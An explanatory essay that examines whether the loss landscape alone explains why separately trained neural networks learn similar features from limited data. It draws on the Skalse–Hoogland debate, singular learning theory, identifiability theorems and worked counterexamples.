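# Does the loss landscape alone explain why neural networks learn similar features from limited data?

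## The claim and what its terms mean

An artificial neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a network to sort photographs starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the network correctly labels nearly every photograph in the training set. Two networks that start with different random weights also finish with different weights. Yet they often give the same answers to new photographs, and researchers who look inside them often find similar features. Researchers call this tendency universality, and they still disagree about its cause.

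One proposal is that the loss landscape causes neural networks to learn similar features from limited data. The loss measures how badly a network does on its training examples, and the loss landscape is the loss as a function of the network's weights. Each setting of the weights is a location, and the loss there is its height. The proposal appeared in November 2023 in the comments under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse (2023). Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same function. Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new inputs after training on few examples.

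Jesse Hoogland, who directs Timaeus, a research organisation that works on the theory, answered with an analogy from physics. Near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, very different materials follow the same laws, and a material's symmetries determine which laws those are. Networks might work the same way, since many details of their design seem to make little difference to what they learn internally. A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that doesn't change the function it computes, and symmetries affect the shape of the loss landscape. A gradual symmetry, such as scaling one weight up while scaling another down to compensate, creates a path along which the loss stays constant. In what Hoogland called the ambitious version of his view, the loss landscape may therefore already contain "all the relevant information you might care about"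 for explaining universality.

Skalse asked whether the claim was about the loss landscape for infinite data or for a small amount. He guessed that it is probably false for a small amount, but said he was not sure and gave no argument in his reply. Whether he guessed right depends on what "landscape", "similar" and "small" mean, and each word can mean several things.

### Training, and what it leaves open

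The architecture of a network is its wiring plan: how many units it has, which unit feeds which, and what each one computes. Once the architecture is fixed, every setting of the weights $w$ yields one function $f_w$ from inputs to outputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the rule that leads from $w$ to $f_w$ the name it still has, the parameter-function map. With $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, the training loss is

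$$L_n(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the network's answer departs from the correct one. The graph of $L_n$ over all settings of the weights is the training landscape. An average over every example that the world might supply, in place of the $n$ examples at hand, gives the population landscape. Skalse's question to Hoogland was which of these two he had in mind.

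Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. Each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. The common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. A random number, the seed, fixes both the starting weights and the order of the batches.

If only the seed changes, the landscape stays the same, so agreement between seeds means that several training runs on one landscape learned similar features. Two architectures have two landscapes, often with different numbers of dimensions. Agreement between architectures is therefore harder to explain from the landscape, because the explanation has to rely on some property that both landscapes share. Hoogland's analogy was about this second kind of agreement.

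Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than the training data can determine. Skalse gives the example of a network with 500,000 weights and a training set of 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Such a network can reach zero training error, which makes it an interpolating network, in a great many ways, some of which perform very badly on new images. To show this, he describes training a network on the training images with their correct labels and the test images with random labels. The network often fits both sets, so the same architecture can express a function that is right about all the training images and useless on the test images.

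Many different functions can fit a small training set perfectly. For example, a function that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no has 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. A training set that gives the correct answer for 64 of those inputs still leaves $2^{64}$ functions, about 18 billion billion, that fit it perfectly. For any one of the remaining inputs, exactly half of these functions return yes. A learner that picked one of them at random would therefore have a 50% chance of being right on each input it had not seen.

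Real networks do far better than that, so something must bias them toward some of the functions that fit the data over others. This is called inductive bias. The part that may come from the training procedure is called optimiser bias. Many researchers think the overall bias is toward functions with short descriptions, which is called simplicity bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, attribute good performance to an interplay of architecture, training algorithm and structure in the data, and try to measure these separately.

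In this dispute, "limited data" means a training set small enough that many functions fit it, so the inductive bias determines which one the network learns. Whether a training set is small depends on the network. Fifty thousand images is a small set for a network that could fit them all and still label every other image at random. Skalse holds that only this regime is puzzling, since classical statistics already explains why a well-behaved learner succeeds once the data have ruled out all the bad functions.

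Different weights can give a neural network the same function. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains that any setting of a network's weights can be changed in some directions without affecting its input-output behaviour. Renumbering the units also leaves the function unchanged. Other changes to the weights keep the training loss the same but change the function, even in a very small network. Suppose that one unit computes $\max(0,\,x-2)$, that the network multiplies the result by a weight $a$ and adds it to the output, and that the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2. The unit outputs zero on all three, so the training loss is the same for every value of $a$. At a new input of 5, the unit adds $3a$ to the output, which can be any number.

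### Three kinds of agreement

Two networks agree in their behaviour when they give the same outputs on inputs that neither saw in training. This is the easiest kind of agreement to check. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite an example in their long review of the field, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Two diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, produced nearly identical images from the same noise even though their architectures were quite different.

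Two networks can also agree in their representations. A representation is the list of numbers, or activations, that a layer of units produces for a given input. Comparing two such lists entry by entry does not work, because unit 17 in one network need not correspond to unit 17 in the other, and the layers may differ in size. Two methods avoid this problem, and both recur in the evidence.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares patterns of similarity. Feed the same thousand photographs to both networks and record the activations at one layer of each, after subtracting every unit's average. For each network, fill in a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns whose entries record how alike the layer's responses to two photographs are (the entry is the dot product of the two lists of activations). The tables have the same size whatever the size of the layers. With $K$ for one network's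 table and $M$ for the other's, the simplest version of the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}^2}},$$

which is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Renumbering the units leaves the score alone, as it should. The weakness is that large entries dominate the sums. If both networks separate animals from vehicles very strongly, their score can be high even though they sort the animals quite differently.

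Model stitching is a more practical test. Researchers split two networks at a middle layer and join the front half of one to the back half of the other with a simple connecting layer, often just a linear map. They train only the connector on the task, then measure the hybrid's accuracy. If the hybrid does about as well as the network that supplied the back half, the front half provides the information the back half uses, up to a simple recoding. The result depends on how simple the connector is, because a powerful one could learn part of the task itself. It can also depend on direction, since one network's front half may work with the other's back half while the reverse combination fails.

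CKA and stitching may give different results. Simon and colleagues report that representations often look alike across seeds, widths and architectures, and more so as models grow larger and better. They also report recent work in which this apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure used, and they list what "similar" should mean as an open problem.

The most demanding kind of agreement between networks is in their features and circuits. A feature is, loosely, an internal variable that tracks something, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a set of connections that computes some features from others. Language models, for example, often contain an induction circuit, in which one component records which word came before each word and another uses that record to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Two networks share a circuit if they do the job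 by the same steps. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have no agreed formal definition of what it means to describe a network in these terms, so claims about shared features and circuits rest more on judgement than claims about other kinds of agreement.

Two networks could compute the same function on every possible input by different internal routes, so an explanation of universality in behaviour might not explain universality in circuits. Networks can also perform equally well on the training set but behave differently on new inputs because they compute their answers in essentially different ways, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress in *You Are What You Eat*.

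### Three readings of "the landscape alone"

Taken literally, the claim is that knowing the loss at every setting of the weights would be enough to work out what separately trained networks will have in common. This is the bare-loss reading. An obvious problem is that all interpolating networks have the same loss, or nearly the same. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a recorded talk, Hoogland (2025) says that two models can reach the same loss in different ways and that the loss is not enough to tell them apart. That remark concerns only the loss of each network, while the full landscape includes more, such as how fast the loss rises around each low point.

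A richer version, the volume reading, adds a way of measuring how much room each region of weight space takes up. Broad valleys then count for more than narrow ones. This really is an addition. Suppose one describes a network by the cube of some weight instead of the weight itself. Every network keeps its loss, but the stretches from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which had equal length, become stretches from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 8. The heights do not determine which of the two descriptions gives the right lengths. In the Bayesian theory that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues set out, the choice is explicit. The probability of a region $U$ of weight space is proportional to

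$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

The exponential comes from the landscape and gives almost no probability to weights with high loss. The factor $\varphi$ is a prior distribution over the weights and has to come from outside the landscape. One suggested choice is something like the random distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

The amount of data enters this reading directly, through $n$. Hoogland's talk has an example with two valleys, one slightly deeper and the other much roomier. With few examples most of the probability lies in the roomy valley. Past a critical number of examples it jumps to the deep one, because the small difference in loss, multiplied by $n$, eventually outweighs the difference in room. (The theory's measure of roominess is the learning coefficient.)

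The path reading also includes the route the optimiser takes, including where it starts, how long its steps are, and which examples it sees when. A large valley is not necessarily easy to reach, and two valleys of the same volume may end up with very different shares of the training runs. Hoogland's recent account of learning has this form. He says that training data and architecture together determine the geometry of the landscape, and that the landscape and the optimiser together determine how training moves over it and which weights it ends on. This reading is the easiest to believe but also the least ambitious, because the optimiser is not part of the landscape and so "alone" hardly applies.

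Later evidence affects these readings differently. Suppose an experimenter draws weights at random, keeps only those that fit the training set, and finds that the resulting networks behave like trained ones. That would support the volume reading and leave little for the path to explain. If two optimisers on the same landscape regularly reach different kinds of solution, volume cannot be the full explanation, but the path reading could still be right. All three readings share a difficulty that neither experiment would resolve. The training loss depends on a network only through its outputs on the training inputs. In the small network above, even someone with a complete record of the path, including the final value of $a$, would need the parameter-function map to compute the output for the input 5.

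### Where the two sides stand

In his 2025 talk, Hoogland treats data as the main factor. He observes that the same architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, and that different architectures trained on the same data often end up with extremely similar representations. He also says that the architecture must be expressive enough and the optimiser must start from a sensible place. This fits the landscape proposal, since the data help to shape the landscape, but it fits other explanations equally well. One possibility is that the data contain features that any competent learner would pick up. Neither observation settles what happens with few examples. With abundant data, we would expect networks to behave alike anyway, because few functions would still fit.

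He also hedges his claims about geometry more than he used to. In the same talk, he says that in the most ambitious case, a correspondence between programs and the geometry of the landscape might let researchers extract "almost all" of the information they want about a network's algorithms. In 2023 he said "all", though he also presented that as a possibility rather than a result.

Skalse argued in 2023 that the parameter-function map largely determines how a network treats new inputs. Changing the architecture, which means changing the map, often has a very large effect on this, whereas changing the optimiser usually has a comparatively small one. He explained that networks do well because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones, and because SGD behaves roughly like a random draw from the settings that fit the data. His evidence for the comparison with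 random draws comes from experiments he contributed to in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). He also doubted Hoogland's premise that most details of the map end up having little effect. He replied that fully connected and convolutional networks (the latter apply the same small filter all over an image) differ noticeably on new inputs, and he expected the same of other pairs of architectures.

Hoogland and Skalse disagree less than this suggests. Hoogland agreed in the exchange that the map fixes a network's symmetries and needs to be understood, but he worried that studying it directly would distract from the geometry. Skalse's own explanation depends on how many weights produce each function, so it is also an argument about volume. They disagree about whether the loss surface retains enough information about the map to provide the explanation. Some of that information could be lost because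 the formula for $L_n$ uses the map only at the $n$ training inputs.

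## What a loss landscape determines by mathematics alone

A training landscape leaves out information about the model, because two different models can have the same landscape. Suppose one model computes $a+bx$ and another computes $a+bx^3$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights, and the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1. Each of these inputs is its own cube, so at any setting of $a$ and $b$ the two models produce the same three outputs. They therefore have the same training loss, whatever the correct answers are and whichever loss function is used.

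Now let the correct answers be −1, 0 and 1. The landscape has one lowest point, at $a=0$ and $b=1$, where both models fit the data perfectly. At a new input of 2, the first model predicts 2 and the second predicts 8. Someone who knew the whole landscape but not which model it came from could not choose between these predictions.

The volume and path readings also fail to distinguish the two models. If both models have the same prior over $a$ and $b$, every region of weight space has the same probability in both, and gradient descent from the same starting point takes both through the same weights.

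The same problem arises with models other than polynomials. Given any image classifier and any finite training set, we can add a fixed step before the network that passes the training photographs through unchanged and replaces every other photograph with a black square. The modified network has the same training landscape and symmetries as the original, but it gives the same answer to every new photograph. Nobody would build such a network, because its design includes the training set, but a theorem about all models would have to cover it.

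These examples compare two architectures, but universality also includes agreement between seeds, which the landscape can sometimes guarantee. If it has a single lowest point, every run that reaches that point ends with the same weights and the same function, although the landscape doesn't determine which function that is. Overparameterised networks have no single lowest point. Consider a model that computes $bx+a(x^3-x)$, with the same three training examples. The weight $a$ has no effect on the loss, as with the unit that outputs zero on all its training inputs, so the landscape has a flat valley along $b=1$. Gradient descent never changes $a$, so runs that start with different values of $a$ end with different predictions at the input 2, where the trained model outputs $2+6a$.

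By contrast, a model that also has a weight $a$ but computes only $bx$ has the same landscape, and all of its runs predict 2. So the same training landscape is compatible with perfect agreement between seeds and with none. If "determine" is meant mathematically, Skalse's guess about small amounts of data was right.

### Unlimited data

Even with infinite data, the loss landscape does not determine the parameter-function map over the data distribution, because the population loss is an average and different sets of errors can have the same average. Skalse originally told Hoogland that it would, in a comment under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, but later added a correction saying that this was wrong.

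For example, suppose that the inputs 1 and −1 are equally likely, that the correct answer is always 0, and that the penalty is the square of the error. A model with one weight $t$ computes $1+tx$. Its population loss is

$$\tfrac12(1+t)^2+\tfrac12(1-t)^2=1+t^2 .$$

A second model computes $-1+tx$. Its errors have the same sizes as the first model's but opposite signs, so its loss is also $1+t^2$. Both losses are lowest at $t=0$, where the first model always outputs 1 and the second always outputs −1. Because the landscapes are identical, they don't determine whether the best model's output is too high or too low.

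Neither of these models can produce the right answer at both inputs. When a model can produce the right answer at every input, all settings with zero loss must give the same outputs on the support of the data, meaning the inputs that the source of the data can supply. This is because an average of non-negative penalties is zero only if every penalty is zero, except at inputs that have zero probability. This can remain true when the answers are noisy. With squared error, the population loss is the variance of the noise plus the average squared distance between the model's output and the mean answer for each input. If the model can express that mean exactly, every global minimiser does so on the support.

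This is a case of universality that holds across architectures, but it depends very little on the shape of the landscape. The agreement follows from the data, the penalty and a flexible enough model, and it would hold whether the valleys were narrow or wide. It is also limited to the minimisers. If the correct answer is always 0, the models $tx$ and $-tx$ have the same loss at every $t$ and agree at $t=0$, but they compute opposite functions at every other $t$.

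Skalse allowed one exception, for classification into two classes without noise, when one considers the loss on each input separately. If the correct label is "cat" and the only other label is "dog", a wrong answer must be "dog", so the losses on individual inputs determine the whole function on the support. With three labels, a wrong answer would leave two possibilities. The exception needs more information than an ordinary loss landscape contains, because the landscape gives only the average loss, and an error rate of 10% doesn't show which tenth of the inputs the network gets wrong.

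Infinite data also don't determine how a model behaves on inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They trained on strings that contain some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No such string begins "abaa", but they could still give a model that prompt and check whether it added enough b's to balance the a's. After ordinary training, models balanced 43.7% of such prompts on average over 20 seeds. The researchers then trained two further models with an extra loss term, which used helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. All three kinds of model reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they balanced these prompts. This proves that the landscape has low points with very different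 behaviour, but doesn't show that ordinary training would reach the ones found with the extra loss term.

Prompts that are merely very rare cause a similar problem. The same researchers studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They proved that, for one kind of synthetic text, a model can match the true distribution as closely as one likes and still fail at in-context learning, because long prompts full of examples are so improbable in that text that mistakes on them hardly affect the loss.

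### The same function with different activations

Agreement in behaviour does not imply agreement in representations. Suppose one layer turns the input $x$ into activations $h=W_1x$, and the next produces the output $W_2h$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, replace $W_1$ with $AW_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$. The output doesn't change, because

$$\big(W_2A^{-1}\big)\big(AW_1\big)x=W_2W_1x$$

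for every $x$, inside or outside the support. The activations, however, are now $Ah$. No dataset of any size can distinguish these networks by their loss.

The change can affect the usual measures of similarity. Suppose a layer with two units has the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on four inputs, and $A$ multiplies the first unit's activation by 10. The CKA score between the original and rescaled activations is about 0.71, although the two networks compute the same function on every input. A nonlinear step between the layers removes much of this freedom. If each unit outputs $\max(0,z)$, we can still renumber the units and multiply each unit's activation by any positive number, as long as the next layer compensates. How a network trains determines which of the equivalent versions it ends up with.

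### Theorems that make representations agree

Identifiability theory studies when data are enough to determine a model's internal quantities, and some of its theorems limit how different two networks' representations can be. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two results that such theorems could establish, that repeated training runs give the same representation up to some simple transformation, and that the representation matches the factors that generated the data. Universality needs only agreement between runs, though a match with those factors would imply it.

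The basic theorem about agreement between runs appears in a paper by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It applies to networks that compute the probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\,f(x)\cdot g(y')}} .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last layer's list of $M$ activations, and $g(y)$ is a list of $M$ numbers that the network learns for each answer $y$. Image classifiers often have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, where the answers are possible next words or pieces of words.

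The proof is short. Suppose that two networks give the same probabilities for every input. Divide the probability of one answer, $y$, by that of another, $y'$. The denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\big(g_1(y)-g_1(y')\big)\cdot f_1(x)=\big(g_2(y)-g_2(y')\big)\cdot f_2(x),$$

where the subscripts refer to the two networks. Different pairs of answers give different equations. If $M$ of them are independent for both networks, one can solve for the activations and get $f_1(x)=Af_2(x)$, with a single invertible matrix $A$ that works for every input. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in their last layer only by the kind of matrix that a neighbouring linear layer can undo.

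The theorem requires $M$ independent equations, which takes at least $M+1$ possible answers. GPT-2 has more than enough, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 and far fewer activations in its last layer. The image classifier ResNet50 has 2,048 activations in its last layer and usually only 1,000 classes, so the theorem in this form doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones.

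Nelson and colleagues extend the idea to earlier layers. They assume that the network's outputs are already identifiable and ask how much the remaining layers stretch or shrink distances between nearby activations. If $1+L$ bounds that distortion, two runs' activations agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. With no distortion, the agreement is exact. A 1% distortion makes the square root 0.14, but a tenfold distortion makes it nearly 10, which may make the bound useless. They acknowledge that it is difficult to test whether a real network meets the condition.

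A more ambitious theorem, from *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024), gives conditions under which a classifier's last layer recovers the hidden factors that generated its inputs, up to a linear map. The theorem assumes that each input comes from a few such factors, such as an object's size and position, and that different factors always produce different inputs. The factors form a point on a sphere, and each class's points cluster evenly around a centre, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly, a bell curve on a sphere). There must be enough classes, with their centres well spread out. The network must also reach the global minimum of the expected cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Two quite different architectures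 that met these conditions would agree because both had recovered the same factors.

In their simulations, a linear map from the activations accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the hidden factors when there were five factors, 100 classes and 1,000 samples. It accounted for 82.1% with twenty factors, and 65.5% with five factors but much tighter clusters. The data met the theorem's assumptions in all three cases, so the shortfall presumably came from the finite sample or from incomplete training. Some violations of the assumptions had little effect. With a normal distribution around each centre, the map still accounted for 99.6% of the variation.

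All these theorems are about global minimisers with infinite data. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), which argues for extending identifiability theory, reports that the theory includes almost no analysis of finite samples and doesn't consider how a network is initialised. The theory therefore cannot explain why networks agree when data are scarce, which is the case in dispute.

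For classifiers trained on finite data, the loss may also have no global minimum. If each training input has one correct label, a network of the form above can bring its cross-entropy ever closer to zero by becoming more confident, but can never reach it. The question is then whether nearly optimal networks have nearly equivalent representations, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they need not.

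Their construction starts with a network whose activations form one cluster per class, each pointing roughly towards that class's list $g(y)$. A second network rearranges the clusters and the lists together, so that they still line up. As all the lists $g(y)$ become longer, both networks become almost certain of the same answers and the difference between their probabilities vanishes, but no linear map can turn one arrangement of clusters into the other. In a numerical version, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the average divergence between the two networks' probabilities from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between their activations under the best linear maps never rose above 0.001.

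Something similar happened in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their activations under the best linear maps was only 0.55. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the last layer had just two activations, so the network had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, and because the two networks' probabilities still differed considerably. On artificial data, wider networks agreed more closely.

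More data also seem to help. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images, varying the number of images. The representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other as the dataset grew, and also as the networks became wider. The effect of dataset size fits both the infinite-data theorem and Skalse's doubt about small datasets.

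### Whether real architectures leave enough of a trace

The best defence of the landscape proposal is to accept the counterexamples but argue that real networks don't resemble them. Architecture and training data together shape the landscape, as Simon and colleagues also note, so architecture and landscape are not rival causes. When a fully connected network and a convolutional one treat new images differently, this isn't evidence against the proposal, because their landscapes differ too. Such evidence would require changing the architecture while keeping the landscape fixed, as the two polynomials do, and architectures in ordinary use don't come in pairs that share a landscape.

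Hoogland argued in the 2023 exchange that a network's symmetries leave geometric traces. His favourite example is a network with one input whose units switch on at different points, so its output is a line with kinks. A unit that adds $w\max(0,x-c)$ changes the slope by $w$ at the point $c$. Moving $c$ changes the function unless $w$ is zero. In that case the kink disappears and the loss is completely flat in the direction of $c$. A function with few kinks leaves more of these directions free, so the landscape around a simple function differs from the landscape around a complicated one. Hoogland expected larger structures, such as loops and conditional statements, to leave traces as well, but he didn't claim to have shown it.

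Skalse constructed a polynomial learner as a counterexample to singular learning theory. Hoogland thought it pathological because its symmetries are the same at every setting of the weights, so they cannot single out simple functions. Skalse agreed that the example was artificial and that the link between simplicity and free directions probably holds for neural networks. But he said the link depends completely on how one parameterises the functions, and that one can construct a parameterisation in which it fails. The network with the black squares is a stronger example, because it has all of the original network's traces but cannot handle new photographs.

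Scarce data also make the traces harder to interpret, because a lack of data creates flat directions that look just like those from symmetries. The model $bx$ has a flat valley because it does not use the weight $a$, while $bx+a(x^3-x)$ has the same valley because $x^3-x$ is zero at every training input. Adding the input 2 to the training set would distinguish them, because only the first valley would remain flat. The traces are therefore least reliable when data are limited, which is when the landscape proposal depends on them most.

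If the proposal is extended from one landscape to many, the landscapes together can determine the entire parameter-function map. Take one training set that contains a single input with the correct answer 0, and another that contains the same input with the correct answer 1. With squared error, the two losses are $f^2$ and $(f-1)^2$, where $f$ is the network's output on that input. Subtracting the second from the first gives $2f-1$, which determines $f$. Repeating this for every input and every setting of the weights recovers the whole map. But computing those losses requires the map, so this version of the proposal only restates the view that the map matters.

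Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, wrote in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that any explanation of why neural networks in particular do well needs an ingredient specific to neural networks. He added that the theory did not yet supply one. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

The proposal can still be true as an empirical claim about the networks people build. These are a tiny and unusual selection from all possible parameter-function maps, and none of them has a built-in mechanism for recognising its own training set. Among them, networks whose training landscapes have similar geometry might reliably behave similarly and learn similar features, even when many functions fit the data. The counterexamples here don't rule this out, but no theorem guarantees it, so the evidence has to come from real architectures trained on small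 datasets.

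## Theories that count how much weight space each solution occupies

If trained networks end up at the solution that occupies the most space among the weights that fit the data, we need a way to calculate how much space each solution occupies. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over about twenty years, describes how quickly the volume of weight space around a solution shrinks as we lower the maximum allowed loss. A rival theory, which Skalse prefers, counts how many settings of the weights produce each function.

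### From volume to free energy

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts from a prior over the weights. Each example raises the probability of the weights that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. The result is the posterior. Nobody trains large networks this way, so the theory applies to them only if gradient descent ends up in roughly the places the posterior favours. Murfet told AXRP that nobody has proved this.

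The posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to the integral $Z_n(U)$ from the volume reading. If $L$ is the lowest loss in the region, the factor $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ equals $e^{-nL}$ at the lowest point and falls by a factor of $e$ each time the loss rises by $1/n$. Weights whose loss exceeds $L$ by much more than $1/n$ add very little, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL}$ times the volume of the weights whose loss is within $1/n$ of $L$, with volume measured by the prior.

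Let $V(t)$ be the volume of the weights whose excess loss is below $t$. In an ordinary bowl with $d$ dimensions, the excess loss is a sum of $d$ squares, so these weights fill a ball of radius $\sqrt t$ and $V(t)$ is proportional to $t^{d/2}$. If the network has ten weights but two of them have no effect, only eight squares remain and $V(t)$ is proportional to $t^4$. Watanabe proved a general rule, which Murfet cites in his comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. For small $t$,

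$$V(t)\approx c\,t^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/t)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. A bowl-shaped loss that is a sum of ten squares has $\lambda=5$, and one with eight has $\lambda=4$. Halving the tolerance $t$ divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$, which is 32 when $\lambda=5$ and about a million when $\lambda=20$. The coefficient therefore measures how fast the volume shrinks as $t$ decreases. Murfet stressed this in his reply to Skalse, because an enormous valley can have the same coefficient as a tiny one.

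The multiplicity $m$ matters where valleys cross, as in the loss $(w_1w_2)^2$, which is zero along both axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, the region with loss below $t$ has volume $4\sqrt t\,(1+\tfrac12\log 1/t)$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. The logarithm comes from the extra low-loss volume near the origin, where the axes cross.

Setting $t=1/n$ and taking minus the logarithm of the integral gives the free energy of a region,

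$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant}.$$

Regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability, and a difference of $x$ between two regions means odds of $e^x$ to 1.

We can put numbers on Hoogland's example of a roomy valley and a deeper one. The roomy valley, A, has a lowest loss of 0.10 and a learning coefficient of 5, while the deeper valley, B, has a lowest loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 20. If we use only the first two terms of the formula, B becomes more probable than A when $0.05n$ exceeds $15\log n$, at about 2,330 examples. With 2,000 examples, the free energies are 238 for A and 252 for B, so the odds are about a million to one in favour of A, although its loss is twice as high. With 2,500 examples, the odds are about 2,000 to one in favour of B.

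Separate runs that behaved like independent draws from this posterior would nearly always end in the same region. Both regions have a probability above 5% only between about 2,260 and 2,390 examples, so we would expect different seeds to split there. This supports the landscape proposal because it explains how runs could agree even though the data allow several kinds of solution. However, the runs would agree only on the region, and the networks in region A might still give different answers to new inputs.

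Two architectures with the same losses learn the same solution at every amount of data only if the difference in $\lambda$ between A and B is the same for both. Suppose a second architecture has the same two losses and the same coefficient for A, but a coefficient of only 10 for B. It would switch to B at about 650 examples, so with 1,000 examples it would learn B while the first architecture would still learn A. A theorem showing that the differences in $\lambda$ match would have to involve properties of the architectures.

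### What the formula leaves out when data are few

The formula is an asymptotic result, so its errors become unimportant as $n$ grows without limit. With few examples, the terms it omits can determine the outcome. Suppose the valley in region A is twice as long as region B's along each of 100 flat directions. This adds a factor of $2^{100}$ to A's volume without changing either coefficient, and it moves the crossover from 2,330 examples to about 3,860. Real networks have far more than 100 directions. With a single example, the first two terms also oddly favor the complicated region B, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and the penalty for complexity disappears.

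Murfet explained on AXRP that he usually has the geometry of the population loss in mind. With few examples, the training landscape can have extra flat directions and therefore a different learning coefficient. If the coefficient has to come from the population landscape, the theory explains what a learner does with limited data by using information that the data don't contain.

One of Skalse's main objections was to the infinite-data limit. Murfet replied that whether the formula is valid at a given $n$ is an empirical question that mathematicians can't settle by proof alone. He said he and his colleagues had so far been pleasantly surprised by how well it worked at fairly low $n$, but that it might not be useful for large language models. This is a reasonable answer for small models, where researchers can compare the formula with the actual posterior. But in giving it, Murfet also gives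 up any claim that the theorem by itself explains learning from limited data.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on singular learning theory (SLT), raises a more technical objection. The theorem keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity, and in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of weights. The essay also objects that small imperfections change the learning coefficient. For example, a loss of $w^4$ has $\lambda=\tfrac14$, but $w^4+0.001w^2$ has $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The second term only starts to dominate when the tolerance is below about one millionth, so a learner with a few thousand examples would behave as if the coefficient were $\tfrac14$, even though the theorem gives $\tfrac12$.

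The essay gives two cases in which this seems to matter. In a network that learns modular addition (addition on a clock face), a different approximation, taken from physics, predicts the free energy correctly. Most of that free energy comes from a roughly fixed contribution per unit, and no single point in weight space dominates. The second case is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices, where the theory needs a clean gap between the directions in which the matrix acts strongly and those in which it does nothing. In trained networks the strengths fade gradually, roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$ for the $i$-th direction, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the 500th direction still has 8% of the strength of the first, and the 1,000th has 6%. The essay reports that the theory's prediction then fails even to leading order, but it omits most of the mathematics.

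### Skalse's polynomials

Skalse built his polynomial learner to support another objection, which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. He argued that a low learning coefficient need not go with a simple function. The learner has 15 weights and computes

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4 .$$

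The training set is a single example, with input 1 and answer 1. The constant function 1 and $x^4$ both fit it perfectly. Skalse considered the constant the better guess because it is simpler. But he claimed that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient, because the weights around it can move in more directions without changing the function. Murfet commented that he wasn't sure, without more thought, which function had the lower coefficient.

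The training landscape doesn't separate them. With squared error, the loss is the square of $\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3+\dots-1$, where the dots stand for the other three products. Changing $\theta_1$ always changes this sum, so the weights with zero loss form a smooth surface that never crosses itself. At every point on the surface, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=1$, whichever polynomial the weights produce.

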